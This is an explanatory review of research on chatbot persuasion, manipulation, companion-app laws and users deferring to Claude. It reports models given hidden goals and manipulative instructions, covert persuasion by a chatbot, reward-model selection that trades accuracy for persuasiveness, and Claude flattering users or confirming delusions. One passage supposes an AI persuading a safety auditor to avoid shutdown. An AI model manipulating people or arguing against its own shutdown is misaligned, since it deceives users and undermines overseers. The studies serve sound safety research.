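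### California's companion chatbot laws

California's SB 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires companies to disclose that a companion chatbot is an AI and to have procedures for dealing with talk of suicide and self-harm. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break, and it must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the legal definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. That coverage matters because far more people in Kirk and colleagues' sample had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT for company or emotional support than had used a dedicated companion.

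Most state bills on chatbots focus on disclosure rather than manipulative design, Karpas reported in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026). Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told her that almost all users know they are talking to an AI. The farewell experiments support Luria's point, because De Freitas and colleagues told participants that Jessie was an AI and the manipulative replies still kept them talking.

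There is little public evidence of how well SB 243 has worked. The farewell audit took place before the law applied, so repeating it would show whether the apps' replies have changed, but not whether the law caused the change. In September 2026, California decided to replace the rules for minors with much stricter ones in SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Companies will have to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. From July 2027, companies that admit children must assess the risks of a new chatbot before releasing it, publish a child safety policy, and turn off lasting memory and push notifications by default. The child-protection bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 include limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher,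 2026).

Turning off notifications removes one way for apps to draw children back. Restricting memory may do less than lawmakers expect, because the AI's access to earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes in Kirk and colleagues' trial. But that trial included only adults and lasted four weeks.

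## How far language models can change people's minds

The companion apps' farewell replies kept people talking without arguing for any opinion. Other researchers have tested how far language models can change people's opinions when instructed to persuade. Their trials, mostly about politics, cover both ordinary commercial chatbots and models adapted to persuade as strongly as possible.

### How the largest trials measured persuasion

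*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the largest such trials. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues.

Participants rated their agreement with statements of a political opinion from 0 to 100. The model then argued for an assigned position over two to ten exchanges, and the participants rated the statements again. The effect is their average final rating minus that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. If the averages were 60 and 50, the effect would be 10 points. That could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a lot, so it doesn't mean one person in ten changed sides.

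Talking to GPT-4o changed participants' opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained. The conversations lasted an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

### What made the models more persuasive

The trials varied several features separately.

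| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | +1.59 |
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | +2.29 |
| Personal information about the participant | +0.43 |
| Further training on 9,000 successful conversations (open models) | +0.26, not significant |
| Replies selected by a reward model (open models) | +2.32 |
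| Replies selected by a reward model (commercial models) | +0.63 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than what developers did after the initial training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size.

Personalisation had little effect. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and gave others details such as age and party as well. No method added more than one point. Personalisation seems to matter less in a political argument than in the advertising studies by Matz and colleagues, perhaps because a model in conversation can already respond to what the person says.

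The researchers also compared eight instructions on how to argue. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from political psychology did worse than this basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

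Later work suggests that this instruction does not work on every model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Kalla and Le found that it made GPT-4.1 much less persuasive. The models they tested still did better than campaign advertising. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition rose by 20 percentage points after a conversation with a chatbot and by 13.5 after a campaign video. But the video lasted a minute at most, so the chatbots had much more time to persuade people.

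### Choosing the reply with the highest score

The reward models described so far predict whether users will like a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues built one that predicts whether a reply will change someone's mind, by training a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations whose effects they had measured. They used it at every turn of a new conversation:

1. The persuading model writes at least 12 possible replies.
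2. The reward model reads the conversation so far with each possible reply, and predicts how persuasive the result will be.
3. The software sends the participant the reply with the highest prediction and discards the others.

This procedure doesn't alter the persuading model. The gain comes entirely from selection, and a simple formula shows what it depends on. Suppose the effects of the possible replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the predictions have a correlation of *r* with the true effects. The expected gain over a reply picked at random is

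gain = *r* × σ × *m*ₖ

where *m*ₖ is how far the best of *k* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.63 for 12 draws and 1.87 for 20. As an invented example, if σ is 1 point and *r* is 0.3, choosing from 12 replies gains 0.49 points a turn and choosing from 20 gains 0.56. Writing more replies therefore adds little, while better predictions or more varied replies can add a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models gained less from selection because their replies were more alike, which corresponds to a small σ.

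When a reward model chose the replies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, their persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. This made the model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems. But the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the improvement did not come from the small model alone.

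A company could use the same procedure to increase engagement, with a reward model that predicts return visits instead of changes of opinion. Meta's model for predicting heart reactions is already close to this.

### The loss of accuracy

Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, according to an automated check that the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The instruction to supply facts made the most persuasive models less accurate.

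| Model | Accurate claims when told to supply facts | Accurate claims with other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

Selecting replies with the reward model also reduced accuracy by 2.2 percentage points in the open models. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive options would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who started out opposed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

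False claims do not seem to have persuaded people better than true ones. A large Llama model told to use invented information made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A more likely explanation for the models' inaccuracy is that a model under pressure to produce many claims runs short of true ones, and a score based on persuasion does not penalise false ones. Training on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points without making the models significantly more persuasive. Developers can therefore improve accuracy without losing persuasive power, but one who measured only persuasion would have had no reason to keep that training.

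### Voters in three countries

People may hold firmer views on candidates than on the policies in those trials. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The US experiment had 2,306 participants, and the researchers told the model to be respectful and to rely on facts, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*

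The model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Czarnek told Science in Poland that the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points the other way. These effects are small, but about four times the size of the effects researchers had measured for traditional advertising in 2016 and 2020. In Canada the effect was nearly three times as large as in the United States, and it fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the model from using facts. The Star's *Studies: AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that David Rand, a senior author of both this study and the *Science* paper, said roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland changed how they said they would vote.

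Models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and according to Nature Asia (2025), a real campaign might not have the same effects.

### Google DeepMind's study of manipulation

The political trials measured persuasion of any kind, honest or not. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, looks specifically at manipulation, which it defines as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. It distinguishes a model's propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative techniques, from its efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour as a result of talking to it. A model could have high propensity and low efficacy, or the reverse.

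The study tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, the UK and India. One group talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. A second group talked to a model with the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

The topics were public policy, investment and health supplements. After giving their final opinion, participants had to decide whether to act on it with money they believed was theirs. Depending on the topic, they could donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group, stake a bonus on their investment strategy, or give up part of a bonus for a trial of a supplement. The researchers told them afterwards that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

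The table gives the share of participants who changed sides, counting only those who started on the side the model or the cards argued against. It also gives the share of all participants who committed money.

| Outcome | Model told to manipulate | Model given only a goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Investment: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
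| Investment: staked the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The models changed opinions much more than behaviour. The investment task was the only one in which they significantly increased the share of people who committed money. Some of that effect may have come from people understanding the choice better after discussing it.

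To measure how often the models used manipulative techniques, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model search the policy conversations for eight of them, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model without that instruction. Yet the two models changed people's minds on policy about equally often. The instruction to manipulate did make a difference in the health task, but the researchers did not measure how often the techniques appeared there.

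Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, and attacks on an out-group with more. These are correlations, and a model may have appealed to guilt because the person was already resisting. The language model that counted the techniques was also unreliable on difficult cases, where it agreed with human reviewers only 57% of the time.

The results differed between countries. For example, people in India strengthened their existing opinions less often on policy and health but were more willing to act. A company that tested its model only on American investors would learn little about the model's effect on Indian patients. The control group had cards instead of a conversation, so the study can't show how much of the change came from manipulation rather than ordinary argument.

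### Against champion debaters and canvassers

Whether AI persuades better than people depends on who the human persuaders are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with several groups of human persuaders. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

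| Persuader | Effect on opinions (points) |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, prepared for about eight hours on average and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers coached them by letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but this did not make them significantly more persuasive.

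When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. Normally it answered in under a second with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. These limits reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. So its advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply, which would matter less in a face-to-face conversation.

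People were poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the other party had lied or made things up. Someone who hears 37 claims in a quarter of an hour can't check most of them and has to decide whether to trust them. So these conversations involved some deference about facts, but not to AI in particular, since participants didn't know they were talking to one.

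In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This follow-up came much later than the one-month check in the *Science* trials, and its results suggest that most of the effect of a single conversation disappears within a year.

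### From opinions to actions

In another experiment, the AI and human canvassers each tried to persuade people to give Save the Children part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI increased the average donation by 21p, and the canvassers increased it by 7p. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

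In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether the methods that change opinions also make people act. They used models to ask 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions, which meant giving their name and email address. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most petition signatures. Instructing a model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. A combination of techniques, including appeals to emotion and help with planning when to act, worked best for signatures. Most of the additional signatures came from people who already supported the cause, so the AI had mostly got people to act on a view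 they already held. A petition is also quick to sign and costs nothing. A model could therefore influence behaviour without changing beliefs, and a test of one may reveal little about the other.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

People in all these trials were asked or paid to have a conversation in which the other side would argue a case. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot that people use for ordinary tasks tries to persuade them without saying so. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice input and other common features. More than 3,000 people used it for four weeks before the experiment began, and their trust in it rose slightly over those weeks.

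The researchers then secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' opinions on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. They told it to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. Other users had a chatbot without this instruction. At the end of the eight weeks, some of these other users had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

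| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But this explains only part of the difference, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people whom the hidden arguments reached. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

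Users of the persuasive chatbot also rated it as more biased and were less inclined to keep using it or recommend it, although they used it about as much during the experiment. In a further test, a reward model that predicts users' preferences scored openly persuasive replies lower than subtle ones. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that a chatbot also becomes less convincing when people think it is biased. A system that maximises engagement would therefore often have reason to avoid arguing with its users about politics. Its makers would have to accept less engagement to push an opinion that users do not share.

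The experiment could overestimate or underestimate how persuasive chatbots can be. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few people have fixed views and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, which probably made persuasion easier. But they gave the model only a restrained instruction, and neither trained it to persuade nor used a reward model to select its replies. Four weeks is also a short time to come to trust a chatbot. People who trusted it more seemed to change their views more (0.060 against 0.021 standard deviations), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

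### Whether an AI could gain power by persuasion alone

Some researchers fear that an AI with no weapons or money could gain power by getting people to do things for it. The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes argued in a 2021 essay, *Risks from AI persuasion*, that persuasive AI might do great harm even if no system ever seized control, for example by helping groups entrench their ideologies.

Elections, court cases and funding decisions often have one winner, so a persuader that is only slightly better than its rivals can win far more than a slightly larger share. The argument therefore does not require an AI that can convince anyone of anything. The persuader can also use what it wins, such as money and allies, in the next contest. There are few champion debaters, but software can hold millions of conversations at once. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if every campaign had access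 to the same AI, the companies that build it could gain influence by deciding which positions it will argue for.

The trials support part of this. Leading models already persuade better in writing than the experts who have competed against them, and practice did not close the gap. Reach is a bigger obstacle. The change in a vote is the share of voters reached multiplied by the average change in each. If each conversation had an average effect of 21 percentage points, as in the basic income experiment, a campaign could move the result by one point by talking to about 5% of voters just before they voted. If the conversations happened many months earlier and only 15% of the effect remained, it would need to reach about a third of voters. These figures are rough, and they assume people would change their vote for a candidate as readily as their opinion on basic income. The results from the US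 election suggest they would not.

Most people also have little interest in discussing politics with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite data from Anthropic showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and that in about one in 10,000 the user asked for a recommendation on how to vote. In a real campaign, voters would also hear from the other side. If both sides used equally persuasive systems, the effects could largely cancel out, although a small advantage would then matter more.

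These limits apply less to an AI that needs to convince only a few people. A system trying to avoid being shut down might have to persuade only one manager or safety auditor, who would already be reading what it writes as part of their job. The trials measured average effects on thousands of strangers, mostly after a single conversation and with little at stake. Nobody has tested how an experienced official would respond to months of argument from a system they work with every day.

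Even a very persuasive system would not necessarily have authority. Participants in these trials moved part of the way towards a position after hearing reasons for it, and most of the movement later disappeared. Persuasion would become authority only if people started accepting a system's conclusions before hearing its reasons, for instance because its earlier arguments had convinced them. None of the trials tested whether people who had been persuaded by an AI on one issue were more willing to take its word on the next.

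## Users who treated Claude as an authority

In the persuasion trials, a model argued for a position that someone else had chosen. A better place to look for deference is in conversations where people ask a chatbot to judge for them, such as whether to leave their husband. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for this kind of deference. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, one at the University of Toronto and one at ACS Research Group.

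### Three ways of handing over judgement

Sharma and colleagues call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the land is scrub when it is home to endangered species, or press them to put economic needs first when they care more about the forest. Or the person might know what they think but, short of time, submit a public comment written by the AI that says something else.

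The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone valued or did next, so they mainly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes. They compare it to a visit to the doctor. Doctors control access to prescriptions and shape how patients understand their health, so they could disempower a patient, but whether they do depends on how they use that position.

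The researchers also measured four "amplifying factors", which are not disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. Anthropic gives the rates of severe cases in its summary of the study.

| Pattern | What counts as severe | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Delegated value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral questions to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
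| Delegated actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Amplifying factor: vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |
| Amplifying factor: attachment | The user's sense of self depends on Claude | 1 in 1,200 |
| Amplifying factor: reliance | The user cannot get through the day without Claude | 1 in 2,500 |
| Amplifying factor: authority projection | The user treats Claude as a master, parent or god | 1 in 3,900 |

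### How Claude classified the conversations

The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers used Clio, a system in which language models read the transcripts and researchers see only summaries of groups of similar conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out conversations that were clearly technical or factual, leaving 110,233, or about 7% of the total. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on all seven patterns.

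To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on the same seven patterns. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating in 74% of the 350 cases and was at most one level away in 96%. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, the screening step discarded about 12% of those that the full classification would have flagged as having moderate or severe disempowerment potential.

That is reasonable agreement for such a subjective task, but it is weak evidence of accuracy on the rarest patterns. One in 3,900 is about 380 of the 1.5 million conversations. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated just one conversation in 10,000 as severe, about 150 of those 380 would be mistakes, and a check of 50 conversations could easily miss an error that rare. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their figures as precise estimates.

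### Titles, permission and surrendered judgement

In severe cases of authority projection, users called Claude "Master", "Daddy", "guru" or "goddess", and described themselves as its servant, child or property. They asked its permission for ordinary things such as going to sleep. They told Claude it knew better than they did, and deferred to it about money and relationships. Some kept this up for more than 100 exchanges.

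If the same rate applied to a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day, about 25,600 of them would be of this kind. This is only an illustration, because other chatbots attract different users and behave differently. One devoted user can also account for many conversations.

Some of these users were probably being playful rather than deferring to Claude. The summaries mention creative role-play and "pet-play", and in 15 to 20 cases the evidence included comments such as "Problem solved, my master" embedded in computer code or in Claude's own replies. Role-play may also explain why severe authority projection was about twice as common as moderate, when severe cases of every other pattern were rarer than moderate ones. The rating instructions list titles such as "master" as a mark of a severe case, so a playful user could be rated severe without first showing moderate signs.

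Sharma and colleagues also sorted 539 of the flagged conversations by the role that users gave Claude. The most common role was an expert, mentor or adviser. The next most common was a subordinate, in conversations where users had told Claude to call them "Master". Under the rating instructions, these conversations should have been rated "none", so including them by mistake inflates the count.

On the other hand, the measure counts only explicit statements that place Claude above the user, such as "I trust your judgment over mine". Someone who follows Claude's advice on every major decision but never says such a thing is rated "none". Deference may therefore be far more common than the estimate of 1 in 3,900.

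The measure of delegated actions captures more of this behaviour. About 1 conversation in 113 received a moderate rating, which means the user regularly hands over significant decisions or keeps asking "what should I do?" For value judgements, about 1 in 210 received a moderate rating, which means the user regularly treats Claude as the arbiter of right and wrong.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with about 5% of those about health. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

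### Beliefs people acted on and messages they regretted

False beliefs most often grew through flattery. A user proposed a theory, Claude endorsed it with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the user built on the endorsement. Claude rarely invented the belief itself. In one group of conversations, users came to see technical glitches and coincidences as proof that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Like the ChatGPT users who suffered delusions, these people treated the chatbot's agreement as evidence for their own ideas.

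Some users delegated personal judgments to Claude. They asked whether a partner was manipulative or whether they themselves were in the wrong, and accepted its answer. Others had Claude write their messages to someone they were dating, emojis included, and tell them how many hours to wait before replying. They sent the messages with few or no changes and came back for more.

The researchers looked for signs that people had acted on what Claude told them. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, users appeared to have acted on false beliefs. Some had ended relationships, confronted supposed conspirators or lost money, and most still held the belief. In 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600, users had done something with Claude's help that they then regretted. Many had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened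 to my own intuition". The second remark comes close to describing misplaced deference, since the writer had a judgement of their own and set it aside.

These rates are probably too low, because most people who regret a message don't return to the same conversation to say so. The researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples to test this part of the classification against. They found no cases in the December sample of users acting on value judgements, but this may only mean that such changes are hard to see in a transcript.

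Among conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential, signs that users had acted on Claude's responses were more common when they treated Claude as an authority. Authority projection of this kind and attachment had the strongest links with such signs. These links fit the idea that deference makes bad advice more dangerous, but people who call a chatbot their master may also be more likely to tell it what they have done.

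### Why training on approval could reward deference

Claude's users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 rated conversations, of which about 80% had a thumbs-up. The share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three kinds. This pattern was consistent across topics, so it isn't just a result of people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

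Ratings fell well below average when users showed regret about something they had done, but stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief and acted on it, presumably because they did not know it was false. A thumbs-up given on the day therefore does not capture later regret or errors that the user never discovers. This is a risk for any developer who trains on such ratings, as OpenAI did in part for its April 2025 update.

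Users chose whether to leave ratings, so the ratings probably over-represent very good and very bad experiences. Each rating in this analysis also covers a whole conversation, so users may have been responding to Claude's warmth or the quality of its writing. Nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that left the decision to them.

Anthropic can train with a preference model instead of raw ratings. A preference model, also called a reward model, learns from comparisons between replies. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited a disempowering answer, for example by ending with a request to be told what to do, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then picked the highest-scoring reply from a growing number of candidates, much as Hackenburg and colleagues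 had selected the most persuasive reply.

The share of disempowering replies hardly changed in either direction as the preference model had more candidates to choose from. It would have fallen if the model had penalised such replies. Selecting replies that this model scores highly would therefore leave the problem about the same, while selecting for raw thumbs-up might make it worse. The test could have missed a modest effect, because the prompts were unrealistic by design and the model that judged which replies were disempowering was inconsistent.

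None of this shows that an engagement goal caused the deference. The study did not compare versions of Claude trained towards different goals, and the preference model it tested had not been trained to maximise use. A company could test for a causal link by randomly assigning users to models that differ only in how heavily their training weighted user ratings, then counting how often each group handed decisions to the model.

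Anthropic emphasises that Claude did not push people in any direction. Users asked for verdicts and scripts, Claude provided them, and the users usually accepted them with little resistance. The company has an interest in describing its product this way, but the summaries support the description. In the terms used so far, this is closest to trading, because the user gets certainty or a finished message and the company gets a satisfied customer. Still, models learn to comply with such requests, and Claude could have asked these users what they wanted for themselves.

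### The rise between late 2024 and late 2025

Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, so the data go back to October 2024. The share of these conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the following year, most clearly after May 2025, but stayed below 10%.

Anthropic released two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, around the time the rise steepened. But the increase continued over several months, and a change caused by the new models alone should have been more abrupt. Anthropic also says that flattery has declined from one generation of its models to the next. If so, an increase in flattery is unlikely to explain the rise.

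People also rated more conversations about personal subjects as the year went on, but this explains only part of the rise, because the rate increased within those subjects too. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating their conversations. Programmers may also have rated fewer conversations as the models made fewer coding errors, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of the sample. The researchers could not separate these possibilities, so the data fit both a growing habit of deference and a change in who rates conversations.

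### When deference is reasonable

Sharma and colleagues state that deference is not the same as disempowerment. Children often benefit from deferring to their parents, and patients from deferring to their doctors. However, the study's ratings do not separate good deference from bad, so someone who repeatedly asks what to do can get the same rating for delegated actions whether the advice is excellent or terrible.

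Raz's main condition for legitimate authority is that people do better by following the authority than by judging for themselves. Claude may well meet this condition for a person with a confusing tax form, or for someone who has no access to a professional. In a later study of Claude, some users said they had turned to AI because they could not find or afford a professional, so their realistic alternative was to guess.

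The condition fails in many of the cases the researchers flagged. Beliefs about what other people think or feel were the most common subject of potential distortion. When a user asks whether their boyfriend is in love, Claude has never met him and has heard only one side of the story, so it is in a worse position than the user to judge. Claude nevertheless answered some users with percentages. Lange advises against deferring to a system that lacks relevant evidence, which would rule out accepting such an answer, however good Claude is at other things.

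Raz also required that getting the matter right be more important than deciding for oneself. A drug dose clearly meets this condition, but value judgements may not. Many people would say that they have to choose between a career and a marriage themselves, even if someone else could predict which option would make them happier. A user who hands over such a choice may lose something even when the advice is good.

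The same disagreement exists on a larger scale. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that some Anthropic employees think humanity should often hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that leaders at Meta and OpenAI objected. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will.

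### Later studies of reliance on AI advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of conversations in March and April 2026 asked what the user should do in their own life. Claude flattered the user in 9% of these, and in 25% of those about relationships. Flattery was twice as likely when the user pushed back (18% compared with 9%). In such cases Claude was deferring to the user, which is the opposite of the user treating Claude as an authority.

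Anthropic then trained its next models on artificial conversations about relationships in which users push back. Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6 in a test where both models continued real conversations in which earlier versions had been flattering. The company acknowledges that other changes to the model may have contributed, and that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or who they would have asked instead.

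Sharma and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which Luettgau and colleagues found in 2025 that people readily follow personal advice from AI, but that it does not improve their wellbeing. People may have followed the advice because it came with convincing reasons, so this is not yet evidence of deference. A trial could test for deference by giving some people poorly justified advice, which they would reject if they were judging the reasons but follow if they fully accepted the AI's authority.

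A chatbot can also weaken the standing of other advisers. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment that gave randomly chosen patients access to a medical chatbot. In surveys, these patients were less satisfied with their consultations and less inclined to follow medical advice, though the samples were small and several estimates were imprecise. The paper suggests that AI may shift authority over information away from doctors. Some of it may pass to patients, if what they learn lets them question recommendations they would once have accepted. This could spare them unnecessary treatment or lead them to refuse treatment they need. The paper attributes the direction of the effects to the cautious safeguards developers build into AI, so the influence here came from a goal other than engagement.

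*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how people's habits change over time. It distinguishes requests that treat an AI as an oracle from requests for help with one's own thinking. A user who asks "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" is seeking a verdict from the AI, whereas one who asks what might make such criticism fair can still make the judgment themselves. Asking an AI to make a decision, explain another person's behaviour or write a personal message from scratch also counts as oracle use.

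Fifty-two American users of ChatGPT or Claude let the researchers' software analyse their chat histories, which contained about 140,000 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Among messages on personal and subjective matters, the odds that a given person's request was an oracle request rose by 40% a year. At that rate, someone who started at 50% would reach about 58% after a year. Oracle requests did not rise significantly as a share of all their messages, partly because people asked for fewer ready-made personal messages. But the total number of messages per person doubled each year, so the number of oracle requests also grew quickly.

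The study recruited only people who already used AI regularly for personal matters, so the trend may not hold for the public. In a large public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the overall share of oracle requests did not change significantly. People also use direct questions to ask for opinions, as when they ask a friend "am I being unreasonable?" without intending to obey the answer. Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether users followed what the AI told them.

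They also analysed about 95,000 messages from an earlier study in which 1,015 people used AI models over a longer period. Some of the models were flattering or biased, and people who talked to those made more oracle requests. If the flattery caused this, training a model for approval could indirectly increase deference by making the model more flattering, which would encourage people to ask it for verdicts. But the measure only covers what people asked for, and a user who has learned that a chatbot will agree may be asking for reassurance rather than deferring to its judgment.

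The 52 users had underestimated how often they consulted AI in this way. When the software showed them the pattern in their own messages, many were surprised and dissatisfied, and said they intended to do it less.

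## The Meta settlement and the European rules on addictive design and manipulation

Cutting down on a service is harder if the company designs it to prolong use. In 2026 that complaint about social media led to two jury verdicts against Meta, a settlement between Meta and most US states, and preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok by the European Commission, the EU's executive. These cases mainly concern how long young people use a service and whether it harms them, and none required proof that teenagers trust Instagram's judgement.

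### The features at issue

| Feature | How it may prolong use |
|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | New posts load before the user reaches the end, so there is no natural place to stop |
| Autoplay | The next video starts by itself, so stopping takes an action and continuing takes none |
| Push notifications | Alerts bring people back after they have left |
| Personalised ranking | The software learns what holds this user's attention and shows more of it |
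| Like counts | People return to see how others have reacted to their posts, and compare themselves with their friends |

Infinite scroll and autoplay are nudges, since users can still close the app. In February the Commission argued that TikTok "rewards" users with new content as they scroll and could push them into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The rewards are unpredictable, because users cannot tell whether they will like the next video. Psychologists have long known that unpredictable rewards, like those from slot machines, make behaviour persistent.

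Ranking makes the other features more effective, because few people would scroll for long through an endless supply of dull posts. Instagram's recommender uses every click and tiny differences in viewing time, according to Gizmodo.

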